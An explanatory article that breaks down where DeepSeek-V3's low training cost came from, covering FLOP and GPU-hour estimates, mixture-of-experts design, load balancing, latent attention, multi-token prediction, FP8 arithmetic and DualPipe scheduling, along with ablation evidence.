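# The efficiency gains behind DeepSeek-V3's low training cost

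## The training run and how its efficiency is measured

DeepSeek-V3 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, with its weights free to download. In the company's own tests it performed about as well as the leading closed models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It drew attention mainly because its final training run took so little computing. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 14.8 trillion tokens of text, a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips and 2.788 million GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor in use for one hour. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made with slower links between chips to comply with export rules.

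Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model trains on raw text, used 2.664 million of those hours, or 96%, and took just under two months. Another 119,000 hours extended the length of text the model can handle to about 128,000 tokens. Post-training, which turned the raw model into a chat assistant, took 5,000 hours. The run's efficiency therefore depends almost entirely on pre-training. That is no longer true of every model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes four weeks of post-training on 10,500 newer chips, which comes to about 7 million GPU-hours if all of them ran throughout.

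DeepSeek estimated that the whole run cost $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. The company said this covers only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, an article in the AI newsletter Interconnects, rejected the figure as a guide to what such models cost, but accepted the engineering and treated the final run's compute as a useful measure of efficiency.

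### Tokens, parameters and experts

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of one. The model is a long chain of multiplications and additions, and the numbers it multiplies by are its parameters, which start out random. Pre-training consists of repeated steps. In each step, the model takes in a batch of text and computes, at every position, a probability for each token that might come next. The training program measures the mismatch between these probabilities and the actual next tokens as a single number, the loss. It then works backwards through the chain to calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, and adjusts each parameter slightly to lower the loss.

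For most of DeepSeek-V3's training run, each step processed 15,360 sequences of about 4,000 tokens, or about 63 million tokens. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by the company's engineers, reports that each step took about 20 seconds. At that batch size, training on 14.8 trillion tokens takes well over 200,000 steps.

A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture of experts (MoE) model splits layers into many small networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. In 58 of DeepSeek-V3's 61 layers, a scoring step picks eight of 256 experts for each token, and one additional expert processes every token. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, calculated from the published configuration that the selectable experts hold about 653 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters. Each token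 passes through one in 32 of these experts, so it uses about 20 billion of their parameters. Adding the parameters that all tokens share gives the 37 billion "active" parameters that DeepSeek reports. The chips still have to store all 671 billion parameters, so the design reduces computation but not the memory needed to hold the model.

### The compute estimate

The usual measure of training compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A standard rule puts the total at six FLOP per parameter per token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) sets out the reasoning. On the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, each parameter costs one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which finds the adjustments, costs about twice as much again. In a mixture of experts only the active parameters count, as Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its methods,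 points out. For DeepSeek-V3's pre-training the sum is

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The same calculation for Reflection's Beam, which has 23.4 billion active parameters and was pre-trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, also gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A new open-weight model in late 2026 could therefore still have a pre-training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's.

The rule gives a slightly low estimate here because it leaves out the computation for attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the ones before it. That computation depends on the length of the text as well as the number of parameters. Zhao and colleagues include it and arrive at about 250 billion FLOP per token, compared with 222 billion under the rule, which would raise the total to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The 37 billion parameter count also omits a small extra module that DeepSeek trained alongside the main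 model and lists separately in its documentation of the released weights. Corrections of this size hardly matter when the question is whether a model needed two or ten times less compute than another, and anyone can repeat the simpler calculation behind the 3.3 × 10²⁴ figure for other models.

If every token used all 671 billion parameters, the same calculation would give 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 18 times as much. That ratio overstates the saving from the mixture of experts, because a dense model could match DeepSeek-V3's ability with fewer than 671 billion parameters. A parameter that most tokens don't use adds less than one that every token uses. The saving should be measured against a dense model that performs equally well.

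Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) made that comparison at small scale in *Towards Greater Leverage*. They trained a mixture of experts with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active, and a dense model with 6.1 billion, both on the same trillion tokens. The mixture of experts reached a slightly lower loss and slightly better test results with about a seventh of the compute. Its total parameters were about 20 times its active ones, so the method that gives an estimated saving of 18 times for DeepSeek-V3 would have overstated the saving here almost threefold. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on an earlier model in the same Ling series, puts the average advantage at only about three times, growing with the compute budget. Figures like this seven and three are called compute-equivalent gains. They measure how many times more compute the older method would need to match the newer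 one.

### From FLOP to GPU-hours

A FLOP count says nothing about how long the chips take. The link between the two is a division:

GPU-hours = total FLOP ÷ useful FLOP per chip per hour.

Chips fall well short of their peak speed because they spend part of the time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into the model's own calculations. To find it, engineers multiply the tokens processed per second by the FLOP each token requires, then divide by the combined peak speed of all the chips. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as the typical range for large training runs.

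Published values of MFU for DeepSeek-V3 range from 23% to 44%, mostly because they were calculated differently. Zhao and colleagues report both 39% and 44% for the same measurement. The higher value counts attention between all pairs of tokens in a text, while the lower one counts only the pairs the model needs, since a token never attends to later ones. Both values are based on the chip's peak speed in BF16, a 16-bit number format. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of AI computing systems, follows the same convention. But DeepSeek did most of the heavy arithmetic in FP8, an 8-bit format in which the chip's peak is twice as high. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) defines MFU using the peak for the format actually in use, as Epoch AI did when it arrived at 23%. Epoch AI also assumed a slower variant of the H800 than the one Zhao and colleagues later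 described; with the faster variant, its method gives about 17%. The MFU values of two runs are comparable only if both follow the same convention.

Under the 39% convention, each chip delivered 385 trillion useful FLOP per second, or 1.39 × 10¹⁸ per hour. Dividing the 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP that include attention by this rate gives 2.67 million GPU-hours, close to the 2.664 million that DeepSeek reported for pre-training. All the inputs come from DeepSeek, so the agreement shows only that its figures are consistent with each other. Epoch AI, an outside group, judged the figures to be in line with what a model of this design should need and found no evidence of under-reporting.

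### Three kinds of saving

Under this division, a run can reach a given ability in fewer GPU-hours in two ways. A better design or training objective can raise the ability gained per FLOP, so the run needs fewer FLOP. Better use of the hardware can raise the useful FLOP per chip-hour, so the same FLOP take less time. These gains multiply, so a model that needs half the FLOP and trains on chips that deliver 1.5 times as many useful FLOP per hour takes a third of the GPU-hours.

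Accounts of DeepSeek-V3's efficiency often mix techniques that made training more efficient with others that cut the cost of running the finished model. The latter matter a great deal to whoever serves the model, but they don't reduce the 2.664 million GPU hours of pre-training.

The table sorts the six main techniques in these terms. The KV cache mentioned in the table stores intermediate results for earlier tokens, which a model rereads each time it generates a new one. An auxiliary loss, also mentioned there, is an extra penalty in the training objective. Developers of earlier mixture-of-experts models used it to keep the number of tokens sent to each expert roughly equal.

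| Technique | What it does | Kind of saving |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Uses 37 of 671 billion parameters per token | Ability per FLOP; running cost |
| Load balancing without an auxiliary loss | Evens out the work of the experts with little disturbance to training | Ability per FLOP |
| Multi-head latent attention (MLA) | Shrinks the KV cache | Running cost |
| Multi-token prediction (MTP) | Trains the model to predict one further token as well as the next | Ability per FLOP; speed when running |
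| FP8 | Does most of the heavy arithmetic with 8-bit numbers | Useful FLOP per chip-hour; memory when running |
| DualPipe | Schedules the work so that calculation and communication overlap | Useful FLOP per chip-hour |

These techniques don't fit into separate categories as neatly as a table suggests. A mixture-of-experts model spreads its experts over many chips, and the added traffic between chips lowers the useful FLOP per chip-hour. DualPipe is partly meant to recover that loss. Balancing the load across experts keeps all the chips busy, but the older penalty did this too, so the newer method's added benefit is a more capable model. Multi-token prediction adds some arithmetic to every training step, so it increases efficiency only if it improves the model enough to make up for the extra computation.

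GPU-hours alone don't measure ability per FLOP, because the run would have taken the same 2.788 million hours if the resulting model had been poor.

### Kinds of evidence

Some of the savings can be calculated from the published layer sizes, which give close to exact figures for the FLOP per token and the memory the KV cache needs. These figures don't show whether the more efficient design is as capable as the one it replaced.

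Developers isolate the effect of a technique by running ablations, experiments that add or remove one component and keep the rest the same. DeepSeek ran ablations of multi-token prediction and its load-balancing method on two models, with 15.7 billion and 228.7 billion total parameters. By the six-FLOP rule, training the larger model for the multi-token test took about 7 × 10²² FLOP, about 2% of the final run's compute. Zhao and colleagues say that exhaustive ablations at full size would have been prohibitively expensive. The team tested each technique extensively on small models, tuned it briefly at larger scale, and then combined all of them in a single full run. Applying an ablation's result to the final run is therefore an extrapolation, since that run used nearly fifty times the compute and included five other techniques.

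Hardware measurements, such as the 20 seconds per step, come from full-scale systems and show how fast the chips worked. Quantifying the saving from FP8 or DualPipe also requires a matching measurement without that technique.

Comparisons with other finished models, such as Meta's Llama series, are the only direct test of ability per FLOP at full size. These comparisons reflect the combined effect of every difference between the models, including their training data. DeepSeek-V3's data, for example, had a larger share of mathematical and programming text than its predecessor's. Interconnects described DeepSeek-V3 as extremely good for the FLOPs it used, but called it debatable which of the techniques had contributed most.

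## Model design: calculations and small-scale comparisons

Four of DeepSeek-V3's six main techniques change the model itself: small experts, load balancing, attention design and extra prediction.

The model represents each token as a vector of 7,168 numbers, which passes through 61 layers. Each layer first applies attention, then processes each token's vector separately. The experts do this second step in 58 of the layers, and an ordinary feed-forward network does it in the other three.

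### Many small experts

Each of those 58 layers has 256 routed experts, from which it selects eight for each token, and one shared expert, which processes every token. Each expert has about 44 million parameters. The layer stores a learned vector for each routed expert. To score an expert, it multiplies the token's vector and the expert's vector number by number, adds up the products and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. The eight highest-scoring experts process the token, subject to a rule that they sit on no more than four servers. The layer then adds up their outputs, weighting each by its expert's share of the eight scores' total. If the scores add up to 4.0, for example, an expert that scored 0.8 gets a weight of 0.2. The layer also adds the shared expert's output at full weight.

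Earlier designs such as Google's GShard used fewer, larger experts. In *DeepSeekMoE*, Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) split each expert into several smaller ones and activated proportionally more of them. This leaves the total parameters and the computation per token unchanged, but increases the number of possible combinations of experts, for example from 120 when choosing two out of 16 to about 4.4 billion when choosing eight out of 64. Dai and colleagues argue that when experts are few, each has to handle unrelated kinds of text, and several end up storing the same common knowledge. Smaller experts can specialise, and a shared expert can hold the common knowledge once.

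DeepSeek trained two models on the same 100 billion tokens, one using GShard, an older mixture-of-experts design, and the other using DeepSeekMoE. Each had 2 billion parameters, with 0.3 billion active. On the Pile, a standard collection of test text, the loss was 1.867 for GShard and 1.808 for DeepSeekMoE. GShard needed experts 1.5 times as large to reach 1.808, which raised its total computation by about 35%. DeepSeekMoE's compute-equivalent gain over GShard was therefore about 1.35 at this scale. Splitting each expert into two smaller ones improved the overall results, and splitting each into four improved them further. The number of shared experts made little difference, since the loss stayed between 1.806 and 1.811 with one, two or four of them.

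Dai and colleagues also compared larger versions with dense models trained on the same data. MMLU, in the last column, is a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

| Mixture of experts | Dense model | Training tokens | Compute, as share of dense | Prediction error on the Pile (MoE / dense) | MMLU (MoE / dense) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16.4 billion parameters, 2.8 billion active | 6.9 billion | 2 trillion | 40.5% | 0.74 / 0.75 bits per byte | 45.0 / 48.2 |
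| 144.6 billion, 22.2 billion active | 67.4 billion | 245 billion | 28.5% | loss 1.876 / 1.905 | 39.4 / 45.1 |
| 142.3 billion, 12.2 billion active | 67.4 billion | 245 billion | 18.2% | loss 1.888 / 1.905 | 37.5 / 45.1 |

The mixtures of experts used 2.5 to 5.5 times less compute than the dense models and predicted text slightly better. The two larger savings are probably overestimates, because the 67-billion-parameter dense model was trained on fewer than four tokens per parameter. A smaller dense model trained on more text would probably have made better use of the same compute.

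All three mixture-of-experts models did worse on MMLU. Dai and colleagues attribute their 16-billion-parameter model's weakness to its having only 0.5 billion attention parameters, compared with 2.5 billion in the dense model. This weakness may not carry over to DeepSeek-V3. Its published layer sizes imply that attention makes up about 11 billion of its 37 billion active parameters, a share close to the dense model's.

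The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* does not compare DeepSeek-V3 with a dense model trained on the same data. DeepSeek-V3 also activates only one in 32 of its routed experts, a smaller fraction than any model in the table, so any estimate of its saving is an extrapolation from those models.

DeepSeek has since moved further in the same direction. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters that activates six of 384 routed experts per layer, or one in 64, and does not limit how many servers each token can be sent to. Training at this size brought sudden jumps in the loss. DeepSeek's engineers traced them to extreme values in the expert layers, which the routing seemed to make worse. One of their two remedies was to choose experts using slightly older parameters for a while after each jump, which slowed training by about 20% while in use. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026)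 describes a September 2026 model that keeps the small routed experts and the shared expert.

### Load balancing without an auxiliary loss

Without a correction, the scoring step can send most tokens to a few experts. The others then get little training, and because different chips hold different experts, most chips wait for the busiest. The usual remedy is an auxiliary loss. The training program multiplies each expert's share of the tokens by its average score, sums the results, and adds a small multiple of that sum to the training loss. Training then lowers the scores of busy experts.

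These scores also determine which expert suits which token, so the penalty can pull them away from the values that predict text best. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) compares several penalty strengths. A weak penalty left the load badly unbalanced, and a strong one noticeably worsened the model's predictions.

DeepSeek-V3 gives each expert a bias, a number that starts at zero. The layer adds the bias to the expert's score when it picks the top eight, but computes the output weights from the original scores. After every training step, the program lowers the bias by 0.001 for each overloaded expert and raises it by 0.001 for each underloaded one.

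Suppose a layer has three experts and picks two for each token. A batch of 300 tokens then produces 600 assignments, an average of 200 per expert. The table shows one token over two steps in which expert A stays overloaded and the other two stay underloaded.

| Expert | Places filled | Token's original score | Score plus bias after one step | Score plus bias after two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
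| A | 280 | 0.502 | 0.501 | 0.500 |
| B | 190 | 0.800 | 0.801 | 0.802 |
| C | 130 | 0.499 | 0.500 | 0.501 |

At first the layer picks B and A. After two steps C overtakes A, and the layer picks B and C. Their weights, calculated from the original scores of 0.800 and 0.499, are 0.62 and 0.38. A token that scored much higher for A than for C would still go to A, so the small adjustments move borderline tokens first.

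Wang and colleagues chose a step of 0.001 by trial. With steps of 0.0001 the load took too long to even out, and with steps of 0.01 it fluctuated late in training. In their 3-billion-parameter model, the auxiliary loss left the busiest expert in a layer with on average 52% more tokens than an even split would give it, compared with only 4% more when they used the biases. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 7.97 with the auxiliary loss to 7.92 with the biases.

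DeepSeek repeated the comparison at the two larger sizes. With 228.7 billion parameters and 578 billion training tokens, replacing the auxiliary losses with the biases raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 70.7 to 74.5. The score on HumanEval, a programming test, rose from 40.2 to 46.3, but the test has only 164 problems, so the gain amounts to ten more solved. MMLU fell from 68.3 to 67.2. With 15.7 billion parameters, most scores also rose, but by less, with GSM8K going from 27.1 to 29.6.

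Text prediction is a steadier measure, and the larger model's loss on the Pile fell by about 0.6%, from 0.656 to 0.652 bits per byte. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, loss is roughly proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so the improvement matches what about 10–15% more compute would give. This conversion is rough and based on one pair of training runs.

A further experiment by DeepSeek suggests that the gain came from balancing the load over a whole batch, as the biases do. The auxiliary loss in these comparisons balanced it within each sequence of text, so DeepSeek also tried an auxiliary loss that works over a whole batch. In models with 1 billion parameters, the validation loss was 2.258 with the sequence-wise auxiliary loss and 2.253 with either the biases or the batch-wise auxiliary loss. In models with 3 billion parameters, the corresponding figures were 2.085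 and 2.080.

So the improvement comes from balancing over a batch, and removing the penalty adds nothing measurable. Balancing over a batch lets a sequence of program code rely heavily on the experts that handle code best, as long as other sequences in the batch use the rest. DeepSeek did find that experts specialised more by subject in the model with biases. DeepSeek-V3 still uses a sequence-wise auxiliary loss, with a weight of 0.0001, to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

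DeepSeek-V4 uses the same method, with the same step of 0.001 and the same small sequence-wise penalty. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which also processes images, has separate biases for image and text tokens because the two may favour different experts. Other researchers now treat the method as an established option. *Binary-Integer-Programming Based Algorithm for Expert Load Balancing in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2025) presents it and the auxiliary loss as the two existing approaches, and *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) describes it as a way to avoid the conflict between balance and specialisation. But the measured gains above all come from DeepSeek's own tests.

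### Multi-head latent attention

For attention, each layer computes a query, a key and a value from each token, all of them vectors. It compares the token's query with the keys of earlier tokens, and the closer the match, the more of that earlier token's value it adds in. DeepSeek-V3 does this in 128 parallel units per layer, called heads. The KV cache stores the keys and values. Each key and each value contains 128 numbers, so storing them in full for all 128 heads would take 32,768 numbers per token in each layer.

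MLA stores a compressed version. One learned matrix reduces the token's 7,168 numbers to 512, and other learned matrices can expand those 512 into keys and values for all the heads. The layer handles the token's position in the text separately, with one extra key of 64 numbers that all heads share. At two bytes per number, the cache takes

(512 + 64) × 61 layers × 2 bytes = 70,272 bytes,

or about 70 KB per token. Full keys and values would take 4 MB, 57 times as much.

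Most models of the time already stored less than the full keys and values. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, uses grouped-query attention, in which groups of heads share keys and values. For each token, it stores eight sets per layer, or 2,048 numbers, across 126 layers, which comes to 516 KB. DeepSeek-V3's cache is about a seventh of that size, because it is 3.6 times smaller per layer and the model has about half as many layers. For a text of 128,000 tokens, DeepSeek-V3's cache would take 9 GB and Llama's 66 GB.

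This saving applies mainly to running the trained model, because pre-training processes all the positions of a text at once and needs no cache from earlier steps. DeepSeek-V3 also compresses its queries, which reduces the memory needed for intermediate results in training, but this benefit is much smaller.

MLA could still have reduced the training compute if it made the model more capable than other attention designs would have. According to Epoch AI, ablations in DeepSeek's paper on the previous model, DeepSeek-V2, show that MLA performs significantly better than grouped-query attention and multi-query attention, a more extreme design in which all heads share one key and one value. Epoch AI added that it was unclear how far to trust these results. Dai and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with multi-query attention struggled on tests like MMLU, which supports the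 case against heavy sharing but doesn't test MLA. The DeepSeek-V3 technical report describes MLA only as comparable to full attention.

The small cache requires extra arithmetic during generation. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on a later model, describes two ways of running MLA. In training and when reading a prompt, the model expands the compressed vectors into separate keys and values for each head. When generating, it works on the compressed vectors directly, which avoids expanding the whole text again for every new token. But each head then handles 576 numbers per earlier token for the comparison and 512 for the values, instead of 192 and 128, or about 3.4 times the arithmetic.

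Epoch AI calculated that attention in DeepSeek-V3 takes as much arithmetic as all the model's parameters once a text reaches about 5,000 tokens. In Llama 3 70B, a smaller dense model from Meta, that happens at around 50,000. With long texts, DeepSeek-V3's speed therefore depends on how fast the chips calculate, while most models' speed depends on how fast the chips read memory. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, says MLA is harder to implement and serve than grouped-query attention, but often the better choice for large models and long texts.

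MLA is the only one of the four design choices that DeepSeek-V4 replaced. DeepSeek-V4's attention layers merge the cache entries of neighbouring tokens. Some layers store one entry for every four tokens and others one for every 128, with a short window of recent tokens kept separately. At a context length of one million tokens, the largest version needs 10% of the cache that DeepSeek-V3.2 would. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also shares entries between layers and stores them in a 4-bit format. Its cache grows by 890 bytes per token, about 1/79 of the figure for DeepSeek-V3.

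### Multi-token prediction

A small extra module makes DeepSeek-V3's second prediction at each position. It combines the main model's final vector at that position with the vector for the actual next token, then passes the result through one more layer of the same kind as the main model's. The main model's output step turns that layer's output into probabilities for the second token.

Training adds the error of this second prediction to the main loss, with a weight of 0.3 for the first 10 trillion tokens and 0.1 for the rest. Because the module starts from the main model's output, training on this error also adjusts the main model. DeepSeek reasoned that each position would give the model more to learn from, and that the model may learn to prepare for tokens further ahead.

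Based on the published layer sizes, the module uses about 1.6 billion parameters per token, more than half of them in a second run of the output step. This adds about 4% to the arithmetic in each training step. DeepSeek tested the module's benefit by training models with and without it, then removing it before evaluation. MBPP, also shown in the table, is a larger programming test than HumanEval.

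| Test | 15.7 billion parameters, without → with | 228.7 billion parameters, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 20.7 → 26.8 | 44.5 → 53.7 |
| MBPP | 35.8 → 36.8 | 61.6 → 62.2 |
| GSM8K | 25.4 → 31.4 | 72.3 → 74.0 |
| MMLU | 50.0 → 53.3 | 67.5 → 66.6 |
| Pile, bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.729 → 0.729 | 0.658 → 0.657 |

Most scores rose, but the evidence is weaker than the nine-point gain on HumanEval suggests. That gain represents 15 more solved problems, and the score on MBPP, which tests much the same skill, hardly changed. The MMLU score rose in the smaller model but fell in the larger one. Text prediction barely improved, so by that measure the module may not have justified its extra 4%. It may have helped with programming and mathematics in ways that average prediction error doesn't capture, but one pair of runs at each size isn't enough to establish that.

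The benefit for running the model is clearer. The module can propose a second token, which the main model checks while it computes the following one. Zhao and colleagues report that the main model accepts 80–90% of these proposals in real use, and that text generation becomes 1.8 times as fast. These figures are consistent, since accepting 80–90% of second tokens yields 1.8 to 1.9 tokens per pass.

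DeepSeek kept the module unchanged in DeepSeek-V4, on the grounds that DeepSeek-V3 had already validated it, but dropped it from pre-training in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Its replacement, DSpark, proposes five tokens at a time. DeepSeek trains DSpark after pre-training, with the main model frozen. Even when the two later train at the same time, DSpark's errors don't affect the main model. This keeps the faster generation but gives up the extra training signal, which suggests that DeepSeek's engineers no longer considered that signal worth the extra computation.

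## Number format and scheduling: measurements on the hardware

The design choices determined how many FLOP DeepSeek-V3's training needed. FP8 and DualPipe determined how fast the chips got through them.

### Arithmetic in 8 bits

Most of that arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which Nvidia's chips do in dedicated circuits called tensor cores. With 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, the tensor cores can do twice as many multiplications per second, and the chip's memory can deliver twice as many numbers. In an explanation of DeepSeek's method, Colfax Research gives the H100's FP8 peak as about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. The BF16 peak is half that.

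The drawback is lower precision. DeepSeek's variant of FP8 has one bit for the sign, four for the exponent and three for the digits. Rounding can change a number by about 6%, and the largest value is 448. Software therefore multiplies each group of numbers by a scale factor that brings the largest one to 448, and divides the factor out afterwards. If a group contains 0.01 and 0.001 and its largest number is 1, the two small numbers become about 0.01004 and 0.00098. If the largest number is 1,000, they become about 0.0087 and zero. Language models produce such outliers, so using a single scale factor for a whole matrix can round many of the smaller values to zero.

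DeepSeek gave each small group of numbers its own scale factor, so an outlier affects only its own group. For activations, the vectors that pass through the model, a group is a 1×128 tile, meaning 128 consecutive numbers from one token's vector. A vector of 7,168 numbers has 56 such tiles. For the parameters, a group is a 128×128 block.

The tensor cores caused another loss of precision. Each number in the result of a matrix multiplication is often a sum of thousands of products, and the H800 keeps only about 14 bits of the running total. When DeepSeek tested sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2%. DeepSeek's code therefore moves the partial sum out of the tensor cores after every 128 products and adds it to a 32-bit total, applying the scale factors at the same time. Two groups of threads take turns, so one keeps the tensor cores busy while the other does the extra addition.

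Attention, the scoring of experts, normalisation, and the model's input and output layers stayed in 16 or 32 bits. The training program also kept a 32-bit master copy of the parameters, because many adjustments to them were too small to register in 8 bits.

To check how FP8 affects the model, DeepSeek trained two mixture-of-experts models, each once in FP8 and once in BF16. One had about 16 billion parameters and trained on 1.33 trillion tokens, and the other had about 230 billion and trained on 0.9 trillion. The loss in FP8 stayed within 0.25% of the loss in BF16, a difference that DeepSeek considers within the random variation of training. If loss scales as compute to the power −0.05, as assumed earlier for load balancing, a 0.25% higher loss would be equivalent to training with about 5% less compute.

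The small tiles were essential for activation gradients, which the backward pass sends from layer to layer. When DeepSeek scaled these gradients in 128×128 blocks, a 16-billion-parameter model trained on about 300 billion tokens diverged, meaning its loss went out of control. DeepSeek attributes the divergence to grouping 128 tokens under one scale factor when a few tokens have much larger gradients than the rest.

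*Every Activation Boosted* (2025) repeated the comparison independently of DeepSeek on Ling-1T, a trillion-parameter model, using the same group sizes. Over 900 billion tokens, the loss again stayed within 0.25% of the BF16 loss, and the average difference was about 0.1%.

### The speed gained from FP8

No published test isolates what FP8 saved in DeepSeek-V3's full run, so an estimate has to come from other systems, which all show much less than a doubling of training speed. According to Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a report on the company's training software, matrix multiplication takes under half the run time in DeepSeek-V3, compared with about 70% in the dense Llama 3 405B. If matrix multiplication took half the run time in BF16, doubling its speed would shorten the run by a quarter, making training 1.33 times as fast.

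Converting numbers to 8 bits also takes time. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) reports that on the H800 this conversion can take nearly 20% of the time spent on matrix multiplication, so its engineers merged the conversion into neighbouring steps. *LoongForge-Embodied* (2026), which covers the training of models for robots, reports that FP8 cut the time for the selected matrix multiplications by 55% but made training as a whole only 13% faster.

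FP8 raised utilisation by roughly 15% for Ling-1T, whose design and FP8 method are close to DeepSeek-V3's. Nvidia trained DeepSeek-V3's design on its newer GB200 chips and measured 1,048 trillion FLOP per second per chip with 8-bit numbers and 857 trillion with BF16, a gain of 22%. The GB200's tensor cores apply scale factors themselves, for groups of 32 numbers, so partial sums don't have to be moved out of the tensor cores for scaling, as they were on the H800.

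Results for other models and chips range more widely. *A Comprehensive FP8 Training Recipe for Reasoning-Enhanced Language Models* (2025) reports throughput gains of 4–19% on models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. In *MXFP8 Training for MoEs*, the PyTorch project, which maintains widely used open-source training software, measured a 30% gain on a Llama 4 mixture of experts. On AMD's chips, PyTorch found that converting numbers to FP8 initially added significant overhead for DeepSeek-V3's design, but its engineers later removed 89% of it.

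If FP8 sped up DeepSeek-V3's pre-training by 15–22%, the same run in BF16 would have taken 3.1–3.3 million GPU-hours instead of 2.66 million. The saving may be larger, because FP8 also halved the volume of data sent to the experts and freed about 16 GB of memory per chip, by Nvidia's estimate. With less memory, DeepSeek might have had to split individual matrices across chips, which it avoided because the H800's links within a server run at 400 GB per second, compared with 900 for the H100.

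### Pipeline stages and bubbles

DeepSeek-V3 is far too large for one chip, so DeepSeek divided its layers into 16 pipeline stages on different chips. The training program splits each batch into micro-batches, which move through the stages in order on the forward pass and in reverse on the backward pass. Later stages are idle at the start of a step until the first micro-batch reaches them, and stages also run out of work at the end, so each step includes idle time called the pipeline bubble.

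In the standard schedule, 1F1B, each stage alternates between one forward and one backward micro-batch once the pipeline is full. ZB1P, one of the schedules from *Zero Bubble (Almost) Pipeline Parallelism* (2024), splits the backward pass in two. One part calculates the gradients that the previous stage is waiting for. The other calculates the adjustments to the stage's own parameters, which aren't needed until the end of the step, so this work can fill idle time. In the paper's experiments, such schedules raised throughput by up to 15% over 1F1B with similar memory use.

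DualPipe uses the same split and also feeds micro-batches into the pipeline from both ends. Each chip therefore works on two stages, such as the first and the last, and the system holds two copies of the parameters.

DeepSeek gives a formula for the bubble under each schedule. In the table, p is the number of stages, F is the time for a forward pass through one stage, B is the time for a full backward pass, W is the part of B spent calculating parameter adjustments, and F&B is the time for a forward and a backward pass that overlap. The last column assumes p = 16, F = 1, B = 2, W = 1 and F&B = 3.

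| Schedule | Formula for the bubble | Idle time, in units of F |
|---|---|---|
| 1F1B | (p − 1)(F + B) | 15 × 3 = 45 |
| ZB1P | (p − 1)(F + B − 2W) | 15 × 1 = 15 |
| DualPipe | (p/2 − 1)(F&B + B − 3W) | 7 × 2 = 14 |

Zhao and colleagues measured a bubble of 2.06 seconds in a step of 19.93 seconds, or about 10%. If bubbles scale by the table's ratios, 1F1B would have left the chips idle for 6.6 seconds and made each step 23% longer, while ZB1P would have added only 0.15 seconds. On these assumptions, DualPipe's advantage over ZB1P comes mostly from hiding communication, which the table's units leave out, and very little from its smaller bubble.

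### Hiding the communication

DeepSeek spread the routed experts of each layer over 64 chips in eight servers, with four experts on each chip. Most tokens therefore have to go to other servers and the results have to come back, in both the forward and backward passes. DeepSeek found that this traffic made the ratio of computation to communication roughly 1:1, so chips that waited for every transfer would be idle about half the time.

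Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* (2025) estimated how much time communication between chips could take. Sending each token's vector to eight experts in each of 58 layers, at 16 bits per number, comes to about 10²⁰ bytes over 14.8 trillion tokens. If all of it went between servers at 50 GB per second per chip, the 2,048 chips would need 11 days and 7 hours just for the outward trip on the forward pass. With the other trips included, Epoch AI judged that communication alone could easily exceed the run's 55 days.

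A chip can't start an expert's calculation until the tokens arrive, so DualPipe has it work on another micro-batch while it waits. DualPipe pairs the forward pass of one micro-batch with the backward pass of another and splits each pass into four parts: attention, sending tokens to experts, expert calculation, and collecting the results. While one micro-batch's tokens are in transit, the chip does the attention or expert calculation for the other. Micro-batches enter from both ends of the pipeline, so each stage has a forward and a backward pass to pair for most of the step.

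In Zhao and colleagues' measurements, this paired work took 13.95 of the step's 19.93 seconds. If communication took as long as calculation and the two did not overlap, this work would take twice as long and the whole step 1.7 times as long.

Nvidia's measurements suggest a somewhat smaller gain. When its engineers trained DeepSeek-V3's design on H100 chips without overlapping communication and computation, communication with the experts took 30–40% of each step, even with DeepSeek's optimised communication code. A pairing scheme similar to DualPipe's reduced this to under 5%. Other things being equal, that makes training about 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast.

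To overlap communication with calculation, DeepSeek reserved 20 of the H800's 132 processor units for communication, which left 15% fewer for calculation. In its Megatron Core report, Nvidia found that reserving 20 units slowed matrix multiplication by roughly 20%. Zhao and colleagues recommend that future hardware use a separate processor for communication.

DeepSeek also reduced the amount of traffic between servers. Links within a server achieve about 160 GB per second, roughly three times the speed of the links between servers. The software therefore sends a token only once to each server that holds one of its experts, and the chips there pass it on over the faster links. Eight experts chosen at random would be spread across an average of 5.3 of the eight servers. DeepSeek's routing rule allows at most four, which cuts traffic between servers by about a quarter or more.

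Epoch AI estimated 11 days by assuming eight separate transfers of 16-bit numbers. With at most four transfers of 8-bit numbers, sending the same data takes under three days at the same link speed. Results still return in 16 bits because that step is more sensitive to rounding.

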